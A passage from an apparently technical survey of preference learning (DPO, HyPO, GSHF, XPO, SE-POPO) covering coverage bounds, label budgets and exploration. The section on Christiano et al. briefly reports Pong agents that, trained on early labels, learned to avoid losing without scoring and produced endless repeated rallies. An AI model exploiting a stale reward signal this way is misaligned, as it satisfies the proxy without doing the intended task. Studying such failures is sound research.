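| 2 | 180,000 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 270,000 | 0.041 | 1.04 |
| 4 | 360,000 | 0.034 | 1.03 |

With all 360,000 labels on base-model pairs, the same formula gives a distance of 2.5. Most of the gain comes in the first three rounds, after which coverage is nearly perfect and only larger batches help. The batches also have to be large enough to start the process. With 20,000 labels per round, the formula gives a distance of 10.5 after round one, which is no better than the starting distance, and the guarantee fails. Based on a refined version of this analysis, Kim and colleagues suggest that labels are most valuable early, when coverage is bad, and at the end, when the aim is precision.

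The lower bound depends on where the responses come from, not on when they are labelled, so in this theory new labels alone are not enough. A developer who kept labelling base-model pairs throughout training would face the same bound as one who labelled them all beforehand.

On-policy sampling still requires many initial labels when coverage is poor. Both routes need on the order of Cov labels before they make reliable progress, because both begin with the base model's responses. On-policy sampling avoids multiplying that number by 1/ε², but when coverage is good from the start, it may not reduce the number of labels needed. With Cov = 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the base-model bound drops to 10,000 labels while the on-policy bound stays at 46,000.

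These figures show how the requirements scale and are not forecasts. They leave out constants, and the constant in the one-step guarantee is in the thousands even before the number of features is included. The base-model bound also describes a worst case constructed by Kim and colleagues, in which the base model rarely gives the informative responses.

The bounds also rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the policy is linear in a fixed list of features, which real language models are not. Some setting of θ must reproduce the best policy exactly (realisability), and that policy's responses must vary in every feature. The rewards must be bounded, and the oracle's verdicts must follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true rewards. If the verdicts don't, Kim and colleagues note, the policy converges to the oracle's preferences instead. They also propose a hybrid design that needs only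 two rounds and test on-policy DPO on language models, but the bounds apply only to the simplified policy.

### What on-policy responses add without new labels

On-policy responses have some value even without labels. Song and colleagues attribute DPO's need for better coverage partly to the KL penalty. PPO measures this penalty on samples from the policy, while DPO applies it only through the responses in the dataset.

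The condition that DPO needs, global coverage, says that for every policy π, every prompt x and every response y,

π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ C_glo.

In the three-answer example, a policy could give C every time, so C_glo is 1/0.01, or 100. For a language model, the condition is impractical if π can be any policy. At least one of the roughly 10^94 possible 20-token responses has a probability of 10^−94 or less, so C_glo is at least 10^94.

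Reinforcement learning with bounded scores needs only partial coverage, which means the same ratio has to be bounded only for policies within some KL limit of the base model. With a limit of 0.67 in the three-answer example, no policy within that limit can give C more than about 27% of the time, so the largest ratio is 27 instead of 100. In both cases the bound on the shortfall is proportional to the coverage constant times √ε, where ε is now the average squared error of the reward estimate on base-model responses.

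The counterexample for DPO uses three responses, but the base model only gives the first two. Suppose η = 0.1 and the rewards implied by DPO's formula, η log(π/π₀), are too low by 0.01 for each of the first two responses. Their probabilities are then each about 10% below their proper values, and the missing probability can go to the third response. This doesn't raise the DPO loss, because the margin between the first two responses hasn't changed. But the base model never gives the third response, so the KL divergence is infinite and J is minus infinity.

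Song and colleagues prove that such a policy is consistent with accurate learning on the data, but they don't prove that DPO training would find it. A language model also gives every response some probability, which keeps the divergence finite, though the damage could still be serious. If the base model's probability for the third response is 10^−94, the KL penalty is about 2, twice the largest possible reward difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

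Reinforcement learning avoids this because a policy that maximises its objective must achieve at least as high a value as the base model, whose KL penalty is zero. If the reward model's scores lie between −R′ and R′, the policy can gain at most 2R′ in score, so its KL divergence from the base model cannot exceed 2R′/η. With R′ = 1 and η = 0.1, the limit is 20. This is an improvement, but a policy within the limit could still always give a response to which the base model assigns a probability of 1 in 485 million, so the coverage constant may be at least that large.

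HyPO adds this control to DPO. Each training step does the following:

1. Take a batch of preference pairs from the starting dataset and compute the DPO loss.
2. Sample new responses from the current policy, without labels.
3. Use these responses to estimate the gradient of KL(π ‖ π₀).
4. Update the policy to lower the DPO loss plus λ times the KL divergence, where λ is a coefficient that the developer sets.

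Song and colleagues compared it with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, averaging over three runs, and used GPT-4 to judge quality:

| Model size | Algorithm | Win rate | KL from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4 billion | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| 2.8 billion | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8 billion | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The drop in KL is large at both model sizes. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, where the standard deviation across runs was about 2.5 points for each algorithm. HyPO's win rates were also lower than those earlier work reported for PPO, although HyPO needs no reward model.

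In a second experiment, Song and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of answers to general instructions, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which tests two-turn conversations, the score fell from 8.10 to 7.75 after DPO but stayed nearly the same, at 8.09, after HyPO.

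### What only new labels can correct

The KL penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not measure whether the move is good. In the three-answer example, raising C from 1% to 20% incurs the same penalty whether C is excellent or worthless. If a frozen reward model overvalues C, only a new label from the oracle can reveal the mistake.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested what happens without such verdicts. It trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without ever seeing the true reward. An oracle compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned from the verdicts, and the agent learned to maximise the predicted reward. Normally the queries continued throughout training, at a declining rate, so the learning was fully online, and it started from random weights.

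In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the preference labels at the beginning of training. This variant had the same budget as the standard method, 700 labels for the robotics tasks and 5,500 for Atari, and the labels came from a simulated oracle that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. The agent kept producing new behaviour throughout training and the reward model kept scoring it, so the variant had plenty of on-policy data and lacked only new labels.

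Christiano and colleagues found that agents performed poorly when the reward model was fitted only to early behaviour. They explain that behaviour changed during training, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. They concluded that feedback has to be "intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". The effect is probably smaller for a language model, which begins with readable answers and has a KL penalty for moving away from them, whereas these agents began with random movements.

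In the game of Pong, for example, some agents trained on early labels learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. A likely reason is that an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips contained plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but little that scoring is good. Labeling had stopped by the time the agent could return every ball, so nobody compared its long rallies with winning shots.

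## How does a hybrid algorithm use its starting dataset?

The Pong agents learned to return the ball from their early labels but needed later labels to learn to score. A hybrid algorithm uses both early and later labels. Its starting dataset trains the first reward model or policy, so even the first batch of new comparisons includes responses from an improved model. The old pairs usually stay in the training data because later batches may never repeat those comparisons. The old pairs also show which differences between responses have been tested well and which have barely been tested.

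Xiong and colleagues give an exact measure of this remaining uncertainty. They describe each response by d numerical features φ and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ. For each labelled pair, let z be the difference between the features of its two responses. Adding up the matrices zzᵀ over all pairs, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix, gives a matrix Σ. The uncertainty about the reward difference along a direction v is then proportional to

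U(v) = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v).

Suppose there is only one feature, which is 1 if a response explaining why the sky is blue mentions scattering and 0 if it doesn't. Then Σ is almost exactly the number of pairs in which one response mentions scattering and the other doesn't. A hundred such pairs give U(1) = 0.1, and 10,000 give 0.01. A pair in which both responses mention scattering adds nothing to Σ.

### GSHF with a good starting dataset

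Each round of the hybrid version of GSHF has four steps:

1. Fit a reward model to all pairs so far, old and new, by maximum likelihood.
2. Put its scores into the formula for the optimal policy. The result is the current policy, π̂.
3. Draw m prompts and, for each one, sample one response from π̂ and one from a reference policy, which is usually the base model π₀.
4. Ask the oracle which response is better, add the m pairs to the data, and return to step 1.

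Running DPO on the pooled pairs combines steps 1 and 2. The final policy may not be the best, so the developer compares the policies from all rounds on a validation set and keeps the one that performs best.

Unlike offline GSHF, this version does not subtract a penalty for uncertainty from the scores, because new labels can correct the reward model where it overvalues a response.

The base model may look like a poor choice for the other response, since it never improves. The reason for using it is that comparisons only reveal differences in reward, so the algorithm needs a fixed point to measure from. Call the difference between a policy's average reward and the base model's its advantage. The trained policy's shortfall is then

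J(π⋆) − J(π̂) = (underestimate of π⋆'s advantage) + (overestimate of π̂'s advantage) − η × KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂).

Every new pair has one response from π̂ and one from π₀, so the new labels directly test the estimate of π̂'s advantage. Nobody can sample from the best policy π⋆, so at first only the starting dataset provides information about its advantage. If the starting dataset is poor, GSHF has to replace the base model in step 3 with a policy that explores uncertain responses.

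### The guarantee and its coverage condition

Let v be the average difference in features between the best policy's responses and the base model's. In their Theorem 2, Xiong and colleagues prove that, with high probability, at least one of the policies from the T rounds satisfies

J(π⋆) − J(π̂) ≤ √(d/m) / γ + w × U_all(v) − η × KL(π⋆ ‖ π̂),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. U_all is the uncertainty given all pairs collected up to that round, and w is roughly √d/γ. The number γ equals 1/(2 + e^B + e^(−B)), where B is the largest length that θ can have. It is small when responses can differ greatly in reward, because the better response then wins almost every time and the verdicts give little information about the size of the gap.

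Larger batches reduce the first term, which comes from estimating the current policy's advantage. The second term comes from estimating the best policy's advantage and depends on how well the data cover the direction from the base model to the best policy. The theorem also requires at least d log T rounds, which is about 36 for ten features. Xiong and colleagues used three rounds in their experiments, so the theorem does not directly explain those results.

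The coverage assumption limits the second term using the starting dataset alone. It requires that

(mT)^(1−α) × U_old(v) ≤ C

for some constant C and some α between 0 and 1, where mT is the total number of new labels. This is much weaker than requiring the old data to cover every possible response. They only have to cover the difference between the base model and the best policy. However, a developer cannot check this condition in advance, because v depends on the unknown best policy.

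The assumption also implies that the old dataset should be about as large as the new one. If a fixed fraction of the old pairs is informative about v, U_old(v) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of old pairs. With a million old pairs and a million new ones, α is about 1/2 and the limit on the uncertainty is C/1,000. With only 10,000 old pairs and still a million new ones, α rises to about 2/3 and the limit to C/100. Collecting more new labels does not lower this limit, because the calculation leaves out the coverage they add. Xiong and colleagues consider comparable sizes realistic because Llama 2's old and new datasets were about equally large.

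When the sizes match, the number of labels needed for a shortfall of ε is on the order of

(d² + dC²) / (γ²ε²).

With ten features, the two parts of the numerator are equal when C² = 10, but the part that comes from poor coverage is 100 times as large as the other when C² = 1,000.

### Why collect new labels if the old ones would do?

If the old data satisfy the coverage assumption, offline GSHF can also learn a good policy from them. The policy's shortfall is guaranteed to be at most 2w × U_old(v). New labels are still useful because U_all(v) can be much smaller than U_old(v).

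Take the scattering feature again. Suppose that 1% of the base model's explanations mention scattering, while the best policy's always do. The starting dataset has 10,000 pairs from the base model, and training on them produces a policy that mentions scattering 90% of the time. The developer can afford 10,000 more labels:

| Data | Pairs in which one response mentions scattering | U(1) |
|---|---|---|
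| Starting dataset alone | 198 | 0.071 |
| With 10,000 more base-model pairs | 396 | 0.050 |
| With 10,000 pairs of one current-policy and one base-model response | 9,118 | 0.010 |

The labels in the starting dataset were good enough to improve the policy, which then produced far more informative comparisons. If training on that dataset had left the policy at 1%, the new pairs would have been no more informative than additional pairs from the base model.

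Xiong and colleagues expect new data to improve coverage in this way in many typical cases, but they do not prove how large the improvement is. When they use the coverage assumption to derive a concrete bound, they ignore the coverage from new data. The bound is therefore conservative and cannot show how much the new labels help.

### Old preferences as a prior

GSHF treats an old label exactly like a new one. The warmPref-PS algorithm of Agnihotri and colleagues instead accounts for how reliable the people who gave the old labels were. It is a Bayesian method, so it keeps a probability distribution over the reward weights θ. It uses the old preferences to make the prior, which is the distribution before new feedback arrives, more accurate.

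The algorithm assumes that an old rater judges responses with weights ϑ, which may differ from the true weights θ. The probability that this rater prefers A to B is

σ(β × (φ(A) − φ(B)) · ϑ), where ϑ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1/λ in each coordinate.

Agnihotri and colleagues use β for the rater's deliberateness and λ for the rater's knowledgeability. Neither is related to the KL penalty here. When β = 0, the rater chooses between responses at random. If the rater sees a reward gap of 0.1, they choose the better response 62% of the time when β = 5 and 73% when β = 10. A high λ means that ϑ is close to θ. If the goal is to adapt a general model to one user, λ represents how closely that user agrees with the public.

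More labels from the same rater compensate for low β, because the errors it causes are independent and average out, but not for low λ, because the same mistaken weights ϑ affect every label. Suppose that two responses have nearly equal reward and one feature determines the difference. If the person whose preferences matter makes n new comparisons at β = 1, the estimate of this difference has a variance of 4/n. The old rater's mistake has a variance of 1/λ². Even an unlimited number of old labels is therefore worth only about 4λ² new ones, which is 100 if λ = 5 and 10,000 if λ = 50.

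After forming the prior, warmPref-PS uses posterior sampling. In each round, it draws one θ at random from its current distribution and gives the response that scores highest under that θ. It then updates the distribution using the numerical score it receives for that response. The random draws lead the algorithm to try responses whose value is still uncertain, and a well-informed prior reduces the number of poor responses it tries.

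Agnihotri and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost by not giving the best response in every round. Their Theorem 4.6 bounds it using K, the number of available responses, and T, the number of rounds. The main term is

√(T × f₂ × (ln f₂ + f₁ × ln(K/f₁))).

Here f₂ is an upper limit on the average number of responses that the old preferences leave in contention, and f₁ is an upper limit on the probability that the best response is not among them. A response stays in contention if it won at least one old comparison or appeared in none. With K = 10, T = 100 and f₁ = 1/T, the main term is 49 if f₂ = 10 and 2.6 if f₂ = 1. Larger datasets and more competent raters reduce both f₁ and f₂.

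In simulations with ten responses, four features and 100 rounds, even five old preferences from a mediocre rater (β = 5) reduced regret by 25 to 50%. The theorem does not explain this reduction, because at β = 5 or 10 its formula gives f₂ = 10, which means all ten responses could still be in contention. The value falls below 10 only when β reaches about 25. The simulations used artificial data and averaged only five runs, so the size of the reduction may not carry over to language models.

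Updating the exact distribution is usually impractical, so the simulations used an approximation that fits θ to the new scores and ϑ to the old preferences, with a penalty of (λ²/2) × ‖θ − ϑ‖² to keep θ and ϑ close. The higher λ is, the more strongly the old preferences constrain θ relative to the new scores. To imitate a random draw, the algorithm adds noise to the scores, leaves out each old pair with probability one half, and varies the prior. A dataset with several raters can have a separate ϑ, β and λ for each.

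The warmPref-PS algorithm needs values for the rater's competence, β and λ, which must be supplied or estimated. Agnihotri and colleagues tested it with wrong values of β or λ, with β estimated from the old data, and with a simulated rater who always picked the response with the higher perceived reward. Performance fell when the competence values were wrong or estimated, but warmPref-PS still did better than the baselines in every test.

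warmPref-PS receives scores online, so its results do not directly apply to an algorithm that collects new preference pairs. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (2025) uses the same measures of rater competence in PSPL, an algorithm that learns from comparisons of whole sequences of actions. In *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) explains that PSPL samples both a reward model and a model of how the environment responds to actions. For a language model answering a single prompt, only the reward model is needed.

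### A starting dataset designed before training

GSHF and warmPref-PS can start from any existing data. Kim and colleagues consider which responses a developer should collect if they could choose freely. They use a G-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics that minimises the largest prediction variance over all possible inputs.

Suppose the base model gives three kinds of answer 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, and an experimenter can measure each answer's reward separately, with some noise. The variance of each estimate is proportional to one divided by that answer's share of the measurements. This ratio is 1.1, 11 and 100 with the base model's shares, and 3 for every answer with equal shares. Equal shares make the largest ratio as small as possible, and in general this smallest possible maximum equals the number of features, d.

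Comparisons complicate this because they cancel out anything that all responses to a prompt share. Kim and colleagues therefore first compute a design over responses for each prompt, using features measured relative to that design's average. They then choose how often each prompt appears. The largest variance of the combined design is at most d², and they leave open whether a better design could reduce it to order d.

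The algorithm then runs two rounds of DPO. Each round uses n labelled pairs, with half the samples from the current policy and half from the design. The design samples in round one make the estimate reasonably accurate in every direction, so the resulting policy has good coverage. Samples from that policy in round two improve accuracy on the kinds of response that the best policy gives.

Kim and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors,

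n = dR² / ε²

labels per round are enough, where R limits the distance between the base model and the best policy and ε is the target error. With d = 10, R = 10 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 100,000 labels per round, before constants. The coverage number Cov does not appear, so the requirement stays the same however rarely the base model gives good responses. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones for on-policy DPO, because the theorem measures error differently, giving more weight to features that vary among the best policy's responses.

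Most of these labels could be part of a starting dataset. In round one, the current policy is still the base model, so the oracle can label the whole batch before training. The design half of round two can also be labeled in advance, leaving only a quarter of the labels to collect after the policy improves.

The datasets that developers collect are unlikely to meet the theorem's conditions. The responses in them come from whichever models were available, which tend to give similar answers, whereas the design spreads its samples to cover every feature. Computing the design requires a fixed list of features, but a language model's internal features change during training. The computation also has to consider all possible responses to every prompt. The theorem shows that a well-chosen starting dataset could remove the dependence on the base model's coverage, but developers do not yet have a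 practical way to build one for a language model.

### How much old data should stay in the mixture?

GSHF keeps all pairs in one pool, so the share of old data falls as new labels arrive, ending at 32% in Xiong and colleagues' main experiment. The on-policy DPO that Kim and colleagues analyse instead trains only on the latest batch, so earlier labels affect training only through the policy that generates the new responses. This keeps outdated comparisons out of the loss but discards labels already paid for.

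*SIMPLEMIX* (2025) draws the preferred and rejected responses for DPO from an existing dataset and from the model with equal probability. In experiments with two 8-billion-parameter models and two public preference datasets, using the same number of pairs for every method, the mixture improved alignment. *SIMPLEMIX* calls the model's responses on-policy, but they came from the policy before preference learning, so the experiments did not test mixing old data with responses from a policy that keeps improving.

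A fixed share also changes how often the algorithm uses each pair. If a run has 25,000 old pairs and 75,000 new ones, an equal mixture uses each old pair three times as often as each new one. This makes sense if the old pairs have better labels or cover something that the new ones lack, but not if they are merely older.

Research on bandits, simpler problems in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an action and observes its reward, suggests that how much an algorithm relies on old data should depend on how long it will keep learning. Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, propose an algorithm that relies on old data in early rounds and explores more when it has many rounds ahead. They prove that it is competitive with both purely offline and purely online learning. Exploring more in longer runs makes sense for preference learning too, because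 the algorithm has more time to benefit from what it discovers, but their theorem concerns numerical rewards rather than preferences.

### Responses from other models

Preference datasets often contain responses from models other than the one being trained. Kim and colleagues note that, in this case, their lower bound for offline learning depends on the other model's coverage instead of the base model's. If a stronger model often gives the kinds of answers the best policy would give, its responses may be more informative than the base model's.

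The best dataset also depends on the goal. *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need* (2025) analyses hybrid reinforcement learning and finds that old data should cover the optimal policy if the aim is a good final policy. If the aim is low regret during training, old data about any inferior policy can also help, because the algorithm can avoid repeating that policy's mistakes. A developer who trains a model privately before releasing it cares mainly about the final policy, so a large collection of bad answers is less useful than one that includes some very good ones.

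Even informative responses can be difficult to train on. Xiong and colleagues cite RSO's developers, who found that offline datasets often make DPO less effective, especially when the responses differ greatly from the target policy's. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) similarly reports that DPO converged slowly and had unstable gradients on a dataset gathered for a different family of vision-language models. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues do, made training more stable.

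It is not clear in advance when this extra fine-tuning will help, so *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) treats the choice of data as a setting to tune. It compares six combinations, which vary in whether they include the extra fine-tuning and whether they use the dataset's own responses or new ones from the model. The old labels apply only to the original pairs, so pairs of new responses need new labels or pseudo-labels.

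### Old labels from weaker models and different raters

A label can become less useful even if it stays correct. *StalePO* (2026) describes this problem in machine translation, where professionals correct a system's output and each correction becomes the preferred response in a pair. A translation service that handles millions of text segments a month cannot afford new corrections every time it replaces its model, so it trains the new model on corrections of an older model's output.

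Suppose the old system translated a contract clumsily and got a legal term wrong. An editor corrected the term but left most of the clumsy phrasing. The new system writes fluently but gets the same term wrong. The old verdict is still right, because the editor's version is better than the old system's. The editor's version also handles the term better than the new system's does, but it is worse in most other respects.

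*StalePO* calls a dataset stale for a given policy if, in a substantial fraction of examples, the preferred response beats the policy's own output on a few dimensions of quality and loses on the rest. A suitable training method would learn from which of the two old responses was preferred without imitating either. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which helped with the vision-language dataset, could do harm here by teaching the new model the old clumsy phrasing.

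Stale responses should be less of a problem for a separate reward model, because it only has to score responses, not produce them. It could learn from old translations of a contract that the correct legal term is better, then reward the current policy for a fluent translation that uses it. But if the old dataset contains only clumsy translations, the reward model has little evidence about which of two fluent ones is better. New labels on the current policy's responses would provide that evidence.

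If old and new raters disagree, the old labels can be wrong for the new purpose. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels from old raters who overestimate the reward gap between long and short answers by 0.2, and 1,000 labels from the target users. Using only the new labels, the developer can estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.06. Pooling all 11,000 labels reduces the standard error to about 0.02 but makes the estimate about 0.18 too high. If the old raters' bias were only 0.02, pooling would be better.

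*Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) discusses an earlier algorithm, MIN-UCB, that uses old data only when their mismatch with the new problem is limited, and otherwise falls back on online learning. The paper argues that a single limit on the mismatch is too crude, because old data may be biased in some directions and reliable in others. It proposes using the data to learn which directions are biased.

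This method would suit preference data well. The original raters might agree with new users about factual accuracy but prefer longer answers, so a developer would want to keep the information about accuracy from their labels and relearn the preference about length. Giving the whole dataset a lower weight would lose some of the reliable information and keep some of the bias. But the method applies to bandits with a known list of features, and a language model has no ready-made list that separates accuracy from length.

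## How does an algorithm learn when it starts with no preference labels?

In the first round of a fully online run, the oracle can only compare the base model's answers with each other. The base model from earlier gives answers A, B and C with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and C is the best, with a reward 1 higher than A's. About two of the first 100 pairs will compare C with another answer, and there is a 14% chance that none will. If there are two such pairs, both against A, C loses both about 7% of the time.

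For its second batch, the algorithm can sample responses from the policy that looks best so far, which mostly improves its comparison of A and B, or it can collect labels for C because C's reward is still uncertain. Most rare answers are rare because they are bad, so much of this exploration will be wasted, but an algorithm that never explores may never learn how good C is.

### A second policy for exploring

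The version of GSHF for a poor or empty starting dataset uses two policies. The main policy, π¹, is the optimal policy for the reward model fitted to all labels so far. The second policy, π², explores. Since π² won't be deployed, its responses don't have to be good, but the oracle's preference labels on them should be informative.

For a candidate policy π̃, let v be the average difference in features between its responses and those of π¹, and let U(v) be the uncertainty measure from the previous section. GSHF picks the candidate with the largest U(v) among those that satisfy

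η × KL(π̃ ‖ π¹) ≤ w × U(v),

where w converts uncertainty into a bound on the error in the estimated reward. The second policy can therefore move far from the main one only if the move brings enough information.

This limit is useful because the best policy, π⋆, very probably satisfies it. By the identity for the shortfall, J(π⋆) − J(π¹) equals the error in the estimated reward difference between the two policies, minus η × KL(π⋆ ‖ π¹). Since π⋆ cannot be worse than π¹, the KL term cannot exceed the error, which is very probably at most w × U. π² is the most uncertain candidate within the limit, so if U is small for π², it is also small for π⋆, and π¹ must be nearly as good as π⋆.

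U for π² eventually becomes small because each batch of labels reduces uncertainty in the direction where it was greatest, and d features leave only a limited number of directions to test. Xiong and colleagues use a lemma that limits the number of rounds in which U can exceed a chosen threshold. With ten features, a threshold of 0.5 and an identity matrix as the starting Σ, the limit is 228 rounds. The limit doesn't depend on how many responses the model could give.

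In their Theorem 3, Xiong and colleagues prove that at least one of the main policies falls short of the best by no more than ε, up to constants, after a number of labels on the order of

d² / (γ²ε²).

Suppose there are ten features, ε is 0.1 and the reward weights have a length of at most 1. Then 1/γ² is about 26, each batch needs about 26,000 labels, and 36 rounds need about 930,000. The bound for the hybrid version also has a term, dC², for poor coverage in the starting dataset. This bound doesn't include that term because the algorithm gets that coverage by exploring.

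### Stand-ins for uncertainty

This algorithm's weakness is that nobody can compute the uncertainty U for a large neural network, which has no fixed list of features. Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for general neural networks an open problem. Developers instead use rougher ways to make the second response different from the first.

One way to get more varied responses is to sample from two checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Anthropic did this for Claude. Meta also varied the sampling temperature for Llama 2. A higher temperature makes the probabilities of different responses more equal. If it applied to whole answers, a temperature of 2 would raise the probability of answer C from 1% to about 7%, but it would also raise the probability of every rare bad answer.

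Another method is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the algorithm keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Xiong and colleagues used n = 8 in their larger online experiment. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8, so the second policy stays fairly close to the first. Eight samples include at least one C about 8% of the time, but best-of-8 selects C only if the reward model already scores it highly. If the first few labels went against C, this method discards it instead of exploring it.

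An ensemble comes closer to measuring uncertainty. The developer trains several reward models separately and treats differences between their scores as a sign that a response needs testing. In an example that Xiong and colleagues describe, the algorithm subtracts the variance of five reward models' scores from their average, which makes it pessimistic. Adding the variance instead would favour responses whose scores vary more. Five models require five times as much training as one, and they can still make the same mistake if they share a pretrained network and labels.

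All of these methods may help in practice, but Theorem 3 doesn't cover any of them.

### Exploring through the DPO loss

XPO, which Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, introduced, needs no explicit estimate of uncertainty. It starts with an empty dataset and the base model as its policy, and repeats these steps:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and one from the base model, π₀.
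2. Ask the oracle which is better and add the pair to the data.
3. Choose the policy that minimises the DPO loss over all pairs plus α × Σ log π(ỹ | x), where the sum is over all the base-model responses ỹ so far.

The number α sets the strength of exploration. Minimising the extra term makes the base model's responses less likely, and because probabilities must sum to 1, other responses become more likely. The DPO loss counteracts this shift only for responses that the oracle has already compared.

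Suppose the first 100 comparisons involve only A and B. The policy can raise C from 1% to 30% and shrink A and B by the same factor without changing the DPO loss, since the margin between A and B stays the same. With α = 0.01, this lowers the extra term by about 0.35, so the update raises C's probability. The policy then generates C often enough for the oracle to compare it with the base model's answers. If C loses ten comparisons with A, keeping it at 30% adds about 6.6 to the DPO loss (with η = 0.28). This is far more than the reduction in the extra term, so the next update lowers C's probability, whereas it would stay high if C had won.

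This is a form of optimism in the face of uncertainty, a standard principle in reinforcement learning. The algorithm acts as if the best outcome consistent with its data were true. Either it is right and gets a high reward, or it is wrong and gets a label that corrects it. The link to XPO comes from DPO's formula for the reward, which rearranges to

η log Z(x) = r(x, y) − η log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

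The left side is the highest value of the training objective any policy can reach on that prompt. For a base-model response with a given true reward, lowering π(y | x) raises the right side. The extra term therefore pushes the policy towards one that would be optimal if there were better answers than those seen so far.

Xie and colleagues prove that, after T labels, the best of XPO's policies falls short by at most an amount on the order of

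(V + R) × e^(2R) × √(C_cov × log|Π| / T),

leaving out logarithmic factors in T. R is the range of the rewards, |Π| is the number of policies the algorithm considers, and V limits how far any of them can move from the base model: η × |log(π/π₀)| is at most V. C_cov is called coverability. It measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover all the policies, whether or not anyone can sample from that distribution.

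In the three-answer example, if the sampler gives A, B and C equally often, no policy can give any answer more than three times as often as the sampler does, so C_cov is at most 3. The corresponding number for the base model is 100, because it gives C only 1% of the time. If it gave C once in 20,000 answers, that number would be 20,000, but C_cov would still be at most 3. This difference is XPO's advantage in theory, but for a language model C_cov can be as large as the number of possible responses, which is enormous. It is much smaller only if the policies under consideration differ in a limited number of ways.

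The extra term also makes the optimisation harder. Xie and colleagues note that the problem is not convex, so training can settle on a poor solution, and they expect optimisation to get harder as η approaches zero. Their theorem assumes that each step finds the true minimum.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) reaches almost the same loss from a different starting point. Its algorithm, VPO, fits a reward model to the labels but favours rewards under which the best policy would score highly. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the fit could raise them all. VPO therefore fixes the average reward of a chosen calibration policy at zero. The reward model can then be eliminated, as in DPO, leaving the DPO loss plus a term that lowers the probability of the calibration policy's responses. If the calibration policy is the base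 model, this is essentially XPO's term. Reversing the term's sign makes the algorithm pessimistic, which suits offline learning.

Unlike XPO, VPO samples both responses from the current policy. VPO's bound on regret, the total shortfall over all rounds, contains the factor e^(2C + C/η), where C limits the length of the reward weights. With C = 1 and η = 0.1, this factor is about 163,000. XPO's bound has no explicit factor that is exponential in 1/η.

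Exploration usually raises regret at first, as it did in a simulation by Cen and colleagues with ten possible responses, averaged over 50 runs. With a suitable α, VPO had slightly higher regret than plain sampling over the first 100 rounds but lower regret in the long run.

### Why large reward gaps need so many labels

XPO's bound still contains e^(2R), and Theorem 3 has a similar factor in 1/γ². Both come from the Bradley-Terry model, under which one-sided comparisons reveal little about the size of a reward gap. This table gives the number of comparisons needed to estimate a reward gap with a standard error of 0.5:

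| Reward gap | Chance that the better response wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | about 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | about 88,000 |

The bounds grow even faster. XPO's factor multiplies the shortfall, so holding the shortfall fixed takes e^(4R) times as many labels. This is about 55 times as many for a range of 1 and about 485 million times as many for a range of 5. The problem may be mild for matters of taste, on which labellers often disagree, but it is serious for questions with a single correct answer. Xie and colleagues called the exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model and noted that all earlier guarantees had it too.

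Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, showed that an algorithm can learn without the number of labels it needs growing exponentially with the maximum reward. They attribute this growth to the common practice of always sampling the second response from the base model. As the policy improves, these comparisons become more one-sided. If two new answers have rewards 5 and 6 higher than a base-model answer, they beat it 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so it takes many labels to tell them apart. In a direct comparison, the better one wins 73% of the time.

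SE-POPO makes two changes. First, it divides training into intervals and keeps the policy that supplies the second response fixed only within each one. At the end of an interval, the newly trained policy takes over that role, so the current policy is always compared with a fairly recent version of itself. Second, SE-POPO replaces XPO's extra term with a bonus for the probability of beating the second policy, as predicted by the rewards implied in the DPO formula. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, raising the reward of a response that already wins adds little to the bonus.

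The first change explains most of the saving. Estimating a gap of 10 directly takes about 88,000 comparisons. With a ladder of eleven responses, each better than the last by 1, estimating the ten small gaps takes about 2,000 comparisons in total for the same standard error on their sum. The number of comparisons grows exponentially with the gap for the direct method, but only in proportion to the square of the gap for the ladder.

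Chen and colleagues prove that the number of labels SE-POPO needs grows polynomially with the reward range. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an existing line of work based on win probabilities instead of rewards.

However, sampling both responses from the latest policy is not always best. Xie and colleagues chose the base model for the second response because two samples from the current policy can explore too little when η is small, even if the base model has good coverage. SE-POPO compromises by keeping its sampler fixed long enough to serve as a reference point, then updating it before the comparisons become too one-sided.

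### The base model as a hidden starting point

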